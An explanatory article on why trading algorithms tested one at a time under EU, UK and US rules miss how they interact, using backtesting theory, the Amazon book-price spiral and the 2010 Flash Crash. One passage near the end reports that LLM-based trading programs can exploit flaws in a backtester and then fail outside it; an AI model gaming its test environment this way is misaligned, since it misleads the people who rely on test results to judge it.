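# Why testing trading algorithms one at a time misses how they interact

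## How trading algorithms work and how they are approved

In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets some or all of the details of an order to buy or sell a financial instrument: whether and when to send it, at what price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. Professionals now usually trade this way. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's securities markets authority, treats professional trading without algorithms as the exception.

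A firm that wants to run a trading algorithm first tests it, usually against recorded prices or in a simplified artificial market. Once someone with the authority to approve the algorithm does so, it trades without anyone approving its individual orders. The test covers only that algorithm, but in the live market it trades alongside many others, written by rival firms, and each responds to what the others do. Algorithms that behaved well in separate tests can therefore move prices together in ways that none of the firms tested. The best-known example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share and futures prices fell steeply and recovered most of the loss in little more than half an hour.

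### The order book and the traders who use it

An exchange keeps an order book for each share or futures contract it lists. The book is a live list of unfilled buy and sell orders, ranked by price and, at equal prices, by time of arrival. These are limit orders. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book until somebody trades at that price or the sender cancels it. A market order has no price limit and trades at once with the best orders waiting on the other side. The highest waiting buy price is the best bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the best offer, and the difference between them is the spread.

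Suppose that the book for one share looks like this:

| Waiting buy orders | Waiting sell orders |
|---|---|
| 300 shares at $10.00 | 300 shares at $10.02 |
| 400 shares at $9.99 | 500 shares at $10.03 |
| 500 shares at $9.97 | 600 shares at $10.05 |
| 800 shares at $9.92 | |

Now a fund sends a market order to sell 1,500 shares. The exchange matches the first 300 with the buyer at $10.00, the next 400 at $9.99, then 500 at $9.97 and the last 300 at $9.92. The fund receives $14,957, only $43 less than if every share had sold at $10.00. But the best bid has dropped from $10.00 to $9.92 and the spread has widened from 2 cents to 10, without any news about the company. A sale of 200 shares would have left the best bid at $10.00.

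Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell without moving the price far, and market impact is the price change that their own orders cause. To limit market impact, large investors rarely send a large order all at once. They use an execution algorithm, a program that splits the order into small ones and sends them over time. Some of these programs spread the orders evenly over the day. Others aim for a fixed share of recent market volume, called the participation rate. If 20,000 shares trade in one minute, a program selling at a 10 percent participation rate will try to sell about 2,000 in the next.

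Splitting the order helps only if other traders place new buy orders at good prices. Say the fund sells its 1,500 shares in five slices of 300, and the first fills at $10.00. If other buyers place new orders at $10.00 after each slice, the fund gets its full $15,000. But the trader who was bidding at $9.99 and $9.97 may suspect more selling is coming and cancel both orders. The second slice then fills at $9.92, although the fund has sold only 300 shares so far. The fund's program and the orders it has sent are the same in both cases.

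A trader who bids at several prices like this is probably a market maker, who stands ready to both buy and sell and tries to hold little inventory. A market maker who buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.02 makes 2 cents a share. Market makers lose money if the price falls before they can sell, so one who has just bought from a persistent seller has good reason to bid lower or stop bidding for a while. Many market makers are also high-frequency traders, which are very fast automated traders with small, quickly reversed positions, though some high-frequency traders make money in other ways. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority examined ten firms that trade with their own money for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). According to the review, algorithmic trading firms are a major source of liquidity in many of the most active markets. They also link separate markets,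 and so have a large influence on prices. Much of the liquidity in an order book therefore consists of orders that programs placed and can withdraw in a fraction of a second.

### From approving trades to approving algorithms

A trader who places orders by hand can ask a superior about an unusual one, and the superior can refuse it. A trading program sends and cancels orders many times a second, too fast for anyone to review them this way. Firms therefore examine the program in advance and give it formal approval for live use, called the sign-off. Afterwards, they step in only when something looks wrong.

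Some firms still have a trader authorise orders, singly or in batches, before they go to the exchange. ESMA holds that the rules on algorithmic trading still apply to these firms, because a program has set the price, the timing or the quantity. Firms also use software to check individual orders. A hard block rejects any order beyond a preset price, value or volume, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold. Execution algorithms split large orders into smaller ones, and ESMA wants firms to apply the volume and value limits to both the original order and the smaller ones. Otherwise, a faulty algorithm could keep sending small orders indefinitely, each of them within the limit.

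The European rules on approving trading algorithms are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 6, short for regulatory technical standard. It fills in the details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, and has applied since January 2018. The UK kept it after leaving the EU. Under Article 5, a person designated by the firm's senior management must authorise the deployment of an algorithm and every substantial update to it. The firm must record when it changed the software, who made the change and who approved it. The regulation distinguishes execution algorithms from investment decision algorithms, which choose what to buy or sell. It exempts an algorithm from testing only if it is an investment decision algorithm whose orders people carry out by hand.

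Several other sign-offs should support that one authorisation. In the FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018), the regulator asked everyone with a task in the process to sign off that it was complete, verified and documented. It praised firms in which an independent committee, with members from risk, compliance, legal, technology, finance, operations and the business itself, reviewed the evidence at each stage. It criticised firms in which a few people, none of them independent, gave a simple final approval. British firms must also certify that the staff who approve algorithms are fit for that job.

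Banks also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises them. In its supervisory statement SS5/18, the PRA expects testing by a competent team that had no part in writing the code. Each department that has its own automated risk control, from the trading desk to risk management, approves the design of the tests on that control and signs off the results. The PRA also treats every variation of an algorithm, such as a regional version, as a new algorithm that needs separate testing and approval.

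After approving an algorithm, a firm must still review it once a year under Article 9 of RTS 6. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit checks it if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. A material change also requires new tests. ESMA's examples include a new rule for setting prices, a move into another market, a different data supplier and the retraining of a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. Its list of examples is not meant to be complete, but nearly everything on it is a change to the firm's own program or to its connections with suppliers and exchanges. The list does not include a rival switching on a new algorithm, although this may change how the firm's own program behaves and the firm would usually not know about it.

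Approval therefore applies to a single algorithm or a single strategy. ESMA defines a strategy as a set of decision logic, implemented in one or more algorithms, that pursues a defined trading objective, and it wants every strategy to be distinguishable and testable. It settled the definition because some firms lumped many instruments and exchanges into one strategy while others claimed to have thousands, and supervisors who saw disorderly trading could not easily tell which strategy had caused it. Trying to identify the strategy responsible, however, assumes that a single strategy caused the disorder.

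Regulators mostly do not test algorithms themselves. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, a study based on 2021 interviews with 19 practitioners, explains that supervisors lack the resources to examine every firm's trading systems in full, so RTS 6 relies on the firms' own managers and control staff. The interviewees mostly supported the aims of the rules, and their firms had generally made an honest effort to comply. The study identifies the main dangers as fatigue, complacency, cost pressure, too much reliance on outside expertise, and risk limits so generous that they seldom restrict trading.

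### What a firm has to test

Article 5(4) of RTS 6 sets out the central duty. A firm's testing methods must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it complies with the regulation and the exchange's rules, and that it "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions". The algorithm must also keep working effectively in stressed markets, and the firm must be able to switch it off where necessary.

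A firm can check most of these duties by examining its own program and the exchange's rulebook. The duty about disorder is different because whether a program contributes to disorder depends partly on how other traders respond to it. In the order-book example, the fund's first sale of 300 shares did no harm when buyers came back, but it started a fall when the market maker withdrew. A tester could not have predicted from the fund's code which would happen. Firms also have no agreed measure of disorder to test against. *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II* reports that when ESMA consulted the industry on these rules, respondents opposed a definition of disorderly trading conditions because markets and trading styles differ so much.

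Articles 6 to 8 cover how a firm tests and deploys its algorithms. Conformance testing, under Article 6, checks that an algorithm works properly with the exchange's order-matching system and processes its data correctly. Article 7 requires the firm to test for unintended behaviour and disorder in an environment separate from its live trading environment. The firm may build this test environment itself or use one from an exchange, a broker that gives it market access, or a software vendor. The separation protects the public from unfinished code, but it also means that the test includes only recordings of other traders, stand-ins for them, or no other traders at all.

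Article 8 governs the first days of live trading. Before deployment, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that firms were cautious at this stage. They introduced algorithms slowly and in phases, and sent small pilot trades that they examined closely. Many also put algorithms that had worked well for years elsewhere through the full review before using them in a new market. A pilot trade does meet other firms' live algorithms, but the small size that makes it safe also means that the firm learns little about market impact. A pilot sale of 100 shares in the book above would leave the best bid at $10.00 and give others little reason to react.

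Firms must also run stress tests. Article 10 requires them to test every year whether their systems and controls can withstand increased order flows or market stresses. The European Commission specifies two tests, both of volume. Firms run their systems at twice the highest number of messages they sent and received in the past six months, then at twice their highest volume of trading over the same period.

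ESMA's current briefing, from 2026, also focuses on capacity in its one paragraph on how firms should conduct stress tests. It concedes that doubling the volume of trading is harder to test than doubling the messages, because a trade runs through a full cycle from order creation to post-trade processing, and it asks for a reasonable level of assurance that the systems can cope. This assurance is useful because a firm whose systems fail in a crisis may be unable to cancel its orders. But a program that passes at double volume can still sell into a falling market as fast as its instructions allow, and the spare capacity then only ensures that its orders arrive.

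The briefing is not binding, and ESMA (2026) announced it as a tool for making national supervisors more consistent with one another. The industry was dissatisfied with the tests before the briefing was published. In the earlier consultation, most respondents wanted more realistic tests of behaviour, and many thought the stress tests produced artificial and therefore unhelpful results. Some proposed more interaction between test environments and live ones.

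In Britain, the PRA's minimum expectations also focus on the bank's own system. Before deployment, the bank should assess latency, the delay between an instruction and the resulting action, both for the trading system and between its interdependent parts. It must also know how many orders per second the system can process in normal and in severe but plausible conditions. The PRA comes closer to addressing interaction when it expects testers to document material differences between the test environment and the live one. The absence of reacting competitors is arguably such a difference, though the PRA does not name it.

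The FCA's two reviews are the best public evidence of what firms do beyond the minimum. In 2025 the FCA found that, of the ten firms it reviewed, some tested algorithms in theoretical scenarios, some fed them recorded data from past periods of market stress (a form of market replay), and some did both. The better firms chose especially turbulent periods and added new ones soon after they occurred. Some simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms from vendors relied on the vendors' simulations. The review contains no example of a firm that tested its algorithm against simulated competitors that react. However, the FCA published only general observations from a small sample, so some firms may have more ambitious simulators that the review doesn't mention.

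### The exchange's part, and the American rule

An exchange receives orders from everyone, so it could be a natural place to test algorithms together. Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), or RTS 7, says what an exchange must require of its members. Before they deploy or substantially update an algorithm, they must certify that they have tested it to avoid contributing to or creating disorderly trading conditions, and explain how they tested it. The exchange must also offer them either a simulator that reproduces the live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions, or just a set of test symbols, which are dummy instruments it maintains for testing.

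The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the regulation, weaken these requirements considerably. An exchange can meet its obligation by offering test symbols instead of building the simulator, and members do not have to use what the exchange provides. The exchange may rely on a member's declaration and does not have to check whether the member's method was adequate or what the test found. In another recital, the European Commission says the test is meant to address how the algorithm reacts to conditions that may create a disorderly market. This covers the market's effect on the algorithm, while the duty in RTS 6 also covers the algorithm's effect on the market.

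RTS 7 contains one test that simulates the activity of many members together. Article 14 requires an exchange to stress-test its own hardware, software and communications under simulated member activity, starting from the highest message count of the past five years. The exchange relies on live supervision to manage its members' combined behaviour. It must monitor their orders individually and in aggregate, and keep mechanisms ready to halt or constrain trading.

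The United States took a different approach with the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that have direct access to an exchange or give their customers such access. They must maintain controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds, orders with erroneous prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. Each firm must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, subject to limited exceptions, and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The rule requires checks on orders as they are entered, but it does not prescribe tests for the algorithms that generate them. An order of ordinary size at a plausible price, within the preset thresholds, will pass even if a hundred other firms are sending the same order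 at the same moment.

### Testing against other firms' algorithms

No regulator explains in these provisions how to test an algorithm against the algorithms of other firms, or requires anyone to do it. The FCA came closest in a passage on good practice in its 2018 review. It commended firms that use dynamic testing environments to find out both how a strategy performs during market disruption and whether it adds to the disruption "in combination with other trading activity". It contrasted them with firms that measure only profit and loss or performance against a benchmark, and therefore cannot show what their algorithms might do to the market.

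This is the right question, but the FCA gave no method for answering it. It did not say whose trading activity it meant, and elsewhere in the review it raised concerns about the combined effect of several strategies, which a firm could study using only its own strategies. The passage is also not a rule, since the FCA offered its examples of good practice as some of the ways to comply, not the only ones. ESMA has since recommended that firms, where feasible, measure the impact of their orders during the trading day and adjust their limits accordingly. That would detect some effects on other traders, but only after the algorithm has gone live.

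Regulators have a fair excuse for their silence on this. A trading firm's algorithms are trade secrets, so no firm can load its competitors' programs into its own simulator. It can instead use a record of what those competitors did on a past day, or write imitations of their programs. An exchange could invite its members to run their real programs together on test symbols, and RTS 7 does not prevent this. But members would have to use the same code and settings that they intend to use in live trading, and they are not obliged to take part.

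## What a test against recorded prices can show

In market replay, which traders also call backtesting, a tester feeds an algorithm recorded market data in its original order and works out what the algorithm's trades would have earned or lost. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes replay as by far the most common way to test a strategy in simulation.

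### From a price list to a replayed order book

The simplest backtest needs only a list of past prices. The tester assumes that the algorithm trades at the last recorded price, or at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. The fund in the earlier example wants to sell 1,500 shares when the best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02. At the midpoint it gets $10.01 a share, or $15,015, although nobody was bidding $10.01. A more careful tester uses the best bid and gets $15,000, although buyers wanted only 300 shares at that price. With a recording of the whole order book, the tester can match the sale against the waiting orders and get $14,957. The $58 difference between the first and last results is about 0.4 percent of the sale. A strategy that makes 0.1 percent per trade in the simplest backtest would lose money in the most careful one.

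Balch and colleagues built a replay from three programs. One acts as the exchange, keeping the order book and matching orders. Another sends it every historical order and cancellation at the recorded time. The third is the algorithm under test, which sends its own orders to the same book. Their recording covered one share from 9:30 to 10:30 and contained 86,615 events. In a replay like this, an order from the algorithm uses up waiting orders, so later recorded orders meet a changed book. But the recorded orders themselves do not change in response, a limit of historical replay that *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) also describes.

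Some testers therefore add a market-impact model, a formula for how far an order of a given size usually moves the price. The best-known formula is the square-root law, which Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, write as

*I* = *σ* × *Y* × (*Q*/*V*)^*β*, with *β* about 0.5.

*I* is the expected price change, *σ* the share's daily volatility (roughly, its typical daily price move), *Q* the size of the whole order, *V* the day's trading volume, and *Y* a constant that studies of real markets put near 0.5. If the fund's 1,500 shares are 1 percent of the day's volume and the volatility is 2 percent, the formula gives 2 percent × 0.5 × √0.01 = 0.1 percent, or 1 cent on a $10 share. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as much, or 2 cents.

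The tester then shifts the recorded prices by this amount and can let the shift fade over time. This is better than assuming no response, but the formula is an average over many past orders, so it predicts the same shift whether or not a market maker cancels its bids. The tester also has to choose the response beforehand. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that generates new orders based on the current state of the book. In the simulator's basic form, a trade's price impact grew in proportion to volume and did not fade after the last trade. Its designers added a mechanism that biases later orders after each trade, and set its strength so that prices would follow a theoretical curve they had chosen in advance.

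### Where replay works well

Replaying recorded prices gives reliable answers when the rest of the market would have behaved much the same whether or not the algorithm had traded. This is roughly true when the algorithm's orders are small compared with the market, because other traders have little to react to. Replay is also a reliable way to find many programming faults. An algorithm that misreads a cancellation or sends an order twice will do so in a replay, and the tester can run the same hour again to find out why.

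A tester can also change one setting while everything else stays the same, which is impossible in a live market. Maciejewski (2026), in *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing*, replayed a full year of futures trading to test an execution algorithm that copies other traders. When another trader places an order, the algorithm may place its own at the same price, and it withdraws its order when the other trader's order ends. The value of copying fell as Maciejewski increased the delay between seeing an order and copying it. However, the traders in the recording could not notice that they were being copied and change what they did.

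*Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) compares a replay with the records of a real trading account run by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Over 98 trading days, the daily returns of the replay and the account had a correlation of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect match. The replay also reproduced 77 percent of the account's trades over its main trading period, matched by security, direction and day. But the replay's total return was 25.8 percentage points too high. Part of the difference comes from a stretch of seventeen sessions in which the real account made no trades, and from holdings it kept for months afterwards. A replay can therefore follow an account closely from day to day and still get its total return badly wrong, even leaving aside how other traders react.

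### What the recording holds fixed

Suppose that *n* algorithms trade in a market, and write *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ for the orders each of them sends during a day. The exchange's matching rules, *F*, turn all these orders into prices and trades:

live outcome = *F*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ).

Each algorithm chooses its next order from what has happened so far, so *x*₂ depends on *x*₁ and *x*₁ depends on *x*₂. A firm that tests algorithm 1 by replay has only the orders *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ that the others sent on the day of the recording. It calculates

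replay outcome = *F*(*x*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ).

The replay and live outcomes are sure to agree only if the others would have sent the same orders whatever algorithm 1 did. To measure the gap, take one number from the outcome, such as the best bid one second after a trade, and compare a day with algorithm 1 to the same day without it. The difference is the sum of two parts:

- own impact: *F*(*x*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ) − *F*(0, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)
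- reactions of others: *F*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) − *F*(*x*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)

In the order-book example, the fund's program sells 300 shares at $10.00. This uses up the best bid, leaving the next one at $9.99. The program's own impact is 1 cent, which a good replay shows. Then the market maker cancels its bids at $9.99 and $9.97, and the best bid falls to $9.92. This 7-cent drop is the market maker's reaction. In a replay the reaction is zero, because the tester has set *x*₂ equal to *r*₂. An impact model replaces the zero with an average of past reactions.

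A recording can't include orders from algorithms that other firms deployed after it was made. Suppose that last week a rival switched on a program that sells 800 shares whenever the best bid drops below $9.95. It would now sell to the last buyer in the book. Last month's recordings don't contain its orders, and an impact model fitted to that data doesn't reflect them either. Fresher data would help, but even a recording from this morning wouldn't show how the program reacts to a bid below $9.95 if the bid never fell that low.

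*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) lists "non-reactive flow" among the limits of its tests, because nobody in the recording changes a price or withdraws an order in response to the programs under test. The paper adds one execution program that does adapt and describes this as a partial remedy. With this addition, one of the *x*'s can respond, but the others remain fixed.

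Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name of performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that deploying a model can change the data it then receives, so a model that did well on the old data may do much worse on the new. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) extended this to several models at once, with the example of banks or colleges whose applicants respond to the policies of all of them. In the formal setup of *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), each player's data come from a distribution that depends on every deployed model. Markets are even harder to analyze, because a market maker's response depends on what it has already bought, while the basic theory assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first.

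When every firm tests only its own algorithm, the first firm examines *F*(*x*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ), the second examines *F*(*r*₁, *x*₂, …, *r*ₙ), and so on. All *n* tests can go well and the live market can still be disorderly, because nobody has examined *F*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ).

### Two booksellers on Amazon

A small example involves just two programs, which set book prices on Amazon rather than trading on a stock exchange. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported that Amazon let outside sellers use software that set their prices according to what other sellers charged. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen recalls that a researcher in his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, and found two new copies on sale, each for more than $1.7 million.

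Michael Eisen, a biologist, watched the page and worked out the two pricing rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. He thought bordeebook probably did not own the book and charged enough to cover buying profnath's copy if anyone ordered it. He had no access to either program, but the pattern held for a week.

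Suppose each seller had tested its program against a recording in which the other charged a steady $100. The profnath program would set a price of $99.83 and leave it there, and the bordeebook program would do the same at $127.06. Both results are reasonable. Now run the programs together, with bordeebook starting at $100:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99.83 | $126.84 |
| 2 | $126.63 | $160.89 |
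| 3 | $160.62 | $204.08 |
| 10 | $848.51 | $1,078.11 |

Each round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. The price keeps growing because this product, the loop gain, is above one. After 52 rounds, a $100 book costs about $23.4 million. The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, again 1.27 times profnath's.

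Replay could also have made an effective fix look useless. If bordeebook had recorded profnath's prices during the spiral and used them to test a rule that charged only 0.1 percent more than profnath, the rule's prices would have followed the recorded ones into the millions. In live use, the same rule would have ended the spiral, because each round would have multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.001, which is just below one.

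The Amazon case is simpler than a stock market because the two programs only posted prices, and neither needed anyone to buy. On an exchange, a price that moves too far can attract other traders who bring it back. The example proves that two rules that are reasonable on their own can produce unreasonable prices together, but it can't show how often this happens among trading algorithms.

### One large order in two artificial markets

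Balch and colleagues compared what happens after a large order in a replayed market and in a market that reacts. For the replay, they used the hour of recorded trading described above. In each run, their test program sent one market order to buy twice as many shares as were waiting at the best offer. They did 100 runs, each a fresh replay with the order sent five seconds later than in the last, and then did the same with 100 sell orders. They compared the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer with its path in a replay without the extra order.

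The price jumped and then moved back towards its old path. After the sell orders, it returned to that path and stayed there. After the buy orders, it did not settle on the old path, according to the paper's conclusion, although an earlier passage describes it as converging after more than a minute. In further runs, with orders of up to ten times the size of the best bid or offer, the price moved further and took longer to come back when the orders were larger.

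The replay almost guarantees that the price returns to its recorded level, because the recorded traders chose their prices on the original day, when the large order did not exist. If the fund's sale pushes the best bid down to $9.92 and the recording contains a $10.00 bid two seconds later, that bid still arrives at $10.00. A real buyer would have seen the lower price and might have bid $9.93.

Balch and colleagues created the reacting market by replacing the recording with 100 simple programs, called zero-intelligence agents, that traded with one another. Each agent chose at random whether to buy or sell, but it set its price from a rough estimate of the share's value and could accept the current market price if that was close enough. The market ran for 1,000 time steps. At step 200, the test program sent an order large enough to take everything on offer within 1 percent of the best price.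 Each of the 100 trials consisted of two runs with the same random numbers, one with the large order and one without, so any difference between them came from the order.

This time the price settled at a new level, for which Balch and colleagues give three reasons. The order left a gap in the order book, though this alone would explain only a brief effect. The agents also held different numbers of shares than they would have otherwise, which changed how much they would pay for more. Finally, some agents accepted the current market price, which the order had moved. Replay leaves out reactions like the last two.

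Balch and colleagues did not conclude that the reacting market was the realistic one. They had no true answer to compare with, because nobody can observe how a real market would have moved without an order it received. They said that a lasting effect fits existing impact models better, but that neither method was certainly better. The two markets also differed in more than their reactions. The large order was a different size in each, and the researchers assumed that one time step in the artificial market stood for 100 milliseconds.

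Evidence from real trading falls between the two results. Nigmatulin and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that the price effect of a large order falls to about two-thirds of its peak soon after the trading ends, and to about half after a period ten times as long as the trading itself. Investors had split these orders into many small ones, so the comparison with a single large order is loose. Still, the comparison suggests that the replay erased too much of the effect and that the agents may have kept too much.

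The error is most dangerous when a program learns from replay. If prices always return to their recorded values after it trades, the program can learn to trade more heavily than it could afford to in a live market. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) warns of such shortcuts and notes that historical data does not contain the prices that would have followed a different large order. More practice on the same recording therefore can't teach the program how others would respond to its trades. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM-based trading, also warns that programs can exploit flaws in a backtester and then fail badly outside it.

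### Measuring what replay misses

Nigmatulin and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of impact. They used five neural networks trained to generate realistic streams of stock-market orders, and inserted a series of 100 small orders into each stream. In one set of runs, the network received the inserted orders as input. In the other, the orders still traded in the simulated book, but the network received no information about them. The price moved at least three times as far when the network received the orders, for all five networks on all five stocks, and more than ten times as far in 16 of the 25 combinations. They ran the same test on an unchanged replay of real data and found no consistent relation between order size and price for any stock. The replay had been the most realistic stream by their measures of ordinary market behaviour, since it consisted of real orders.

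These ratios are a poor guide to the size of reactions in real markets. On one stock, AMD, the networks made large orders four to seventeen times as costly as they are in reality, and the price did not credibly recover afterwards on any of the five stocks. The experiment does show that realistic data and realistic reactions are separate properties, so a tester has to check for both.

Comparing a backtest with live trading avoids the need for an artificial market, but it is hard to tell what causes the differences. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 14 AI trading methods on cryptocurrencies from June to September 2026, both in a backtest and in paper trading, where an exchange handles orders placed with pretend money. For the same method over the same dates, the two returns differed by 6.25 percentage points on average. Ten of the 14 methods did better in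 paper trading, so the backtest was not simply too optimistic. Live traders' reactions cannot explain the gap either, because paper trading orders do not enter the live market.

Four of the methods then traded real money for four weeks. Three earned less than in paper trading over the same dates, by up to 6.38 percentage points. The gap between the price a program intended to get and the price it got was about six times as large as in paper trading. Other traders' reactions may have caused some of this, but Yu and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of delays and ordinary differences in how the orders were filled.

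In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 published studies of LLM traders and could judge how 14 of them treated trading costs. Seven of the 14 disclosed nothing about costs, and none met the full standard. Even subtracting realistic costs from a recorded set of trades would not show how the market would have responded to those trades. Xu and colleagues also write that "a single-agent backtest cannot establish systemic risk," meaning the danger to the market as a whole.

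### Why testing pairs is not enough

A joint test of the two Amazon programs would have exposed the spiral within a few rounds. Firms or exchanges might therefore consider testing trading algorithms in pairs, if they could get access to the programs. But *n* algorithms form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 algorithms and 4,950 for 100. If each of the 100 has five settings, every pair needs 25 tests, for a total of 123,750. Every update to one algorithm means testing it against the other 99 again.

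Three algorithms might fail together even if every pair of them passed. Imagine programs that each sell 60 shares for every 100 that the others sold in the previous minute. With two of them in the market, if one sells 100 shares, the other sells 60, then the first sells 36, and the selling dies out, so every pair passes. With three, if one sells 100 shares, the other two sell 60 each, or 120 in total. The three then sell 144 between them in the next minute and 173 in the minute after that. Testers would have to try every group of two or more algorithms to rule out such cases, and 20 algorithms form 1,048,555 such groups.

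## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices in the United States were already falling on 6 May 2010 because investors feared that Greece would default on its debts, and in the afternoon they crashed. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share markets, investigated together. On 30 September their staffs published the main account of the day, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions.

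The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), in an electronic order book. Investors can also buy the index through SPY, a fund whose shares trade on the stock exchanges. In slides for a joint meeting that May, the SEC and CFTC (2010) gave preliminary figures for the losses since the previous day's close. All times here are Eastern.

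| Time | E-mini | SPY | Dow Jones index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | −1.78% | −1.81% | −1.51% |
| 2:40 | −4.43% | −4.45% | −3.91% |
| Lowest point, 2:45–2:47 | −9.18% | −10.12% | −9.16% |
| 3:00 | −5.12% | −5.05% | −5.00% |
| 4:00 | −3.48% | −3.37% | −3.26% |

Bad news can explain much of the loss before 2:40, but not why the E-mini lost almost five more percentage points in under six minutes and regained four of them by 3:00.

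### The sale of 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. It wanted to hedge the shares it owned with a position that would gain if they lost value. It used an execution algorithm set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

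The CFTC and SEC staffs found only two other one-day selling programs as large as this one in the E-mini in the preceding twelve months, and the same company had run one of them. On that occasion its traders entered some orders by hand and used several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the company completed the whole sale in about 20 minutes, roughly fifteen times as fast.

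The comparison shows that a sale of 75,000 contracts need not cause a crash, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the algorithm, because the market was also weaker on 6 May. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had shrunk by more than half since early morning.

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, along with investors who wanted to hold them and arbitrageurs, who buy an asset where it is cheaper and sell its equivalent where it is more expensive. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold SPY or the underlying shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. The high-frequency traders built up a combined position of about 3,300 contracts. From 2:41 through 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of these to the remaining bidders while the mutual fund company's program was also selling. The E-mini and SPY each fell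 about 3 percent in those four minutes.

From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators' staffs called this hot-potato trading because the intermediaries were rapidly passing the same positions among themselves without finding a final buyer. The price fell another 1.7 percent during those seconds.

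Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argues that hot-potato trading among intermediaries sped up the large sale. The program counted every trade as volume, so each 10,000 contracts that intermediaries passed around led it to offer another 900. But the 14-second burst came too late to speed up the sale much before the low point, because the program based its orders on the previous minute's volume and would have made most of its response afterwards. Hot-potato trading could have deepened the fall much only if intermediaries had also traded heavily with one another in the preceding minutes. That is plausible, because volume per minute over the whole episode was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

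By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. The program had sold an average of about 2,600 contracts a minute. At that rate, it alone could have used up the remaining buy orders in 24 seconds if no new ones had arrived.

### The pause and the spread to shares

At that moment the CME's Stop Logic Functionality, an automatic safeguard, halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to trade once the price reaches a chosen level. One stop order can move the price far enough to trigger the next. When the exchange's software detects that such a chain would move the E-mini beyond a limit, then set at 6 index points, it stops matching orders. Traders can still send, change and cancel orders during the pause.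 An auction then sets a single reopening price, as it does each morning.

When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise. The mutual fund company's program kept selling under the same instructions until about 2:51. It sold its last 40,000 contracts while the price was rising, at an average of more than 7,000 a minute, nearly three times its pace during the fall. Its selling therefore can't have determined the direction of the price by itself. The difference was that other traders were now willing to buy. The timing suggests that the pause gave them the chance to return, although a single episode can't prove that prices would otherwise have kept falling.

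Individual shares then ran into trouble. Many firms that supplied liquidity there had systems that paused trading automatically when prices moved past preset thresholds. Staff would then check what had happened before restarting the programs. In interviews with CFTC and SEC staff, firms said they worried about faulty data, their own losses and the chance that exchanges would later cancel some trades and not others. Some also feared that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms then quoted wider spreads or smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market altogether.

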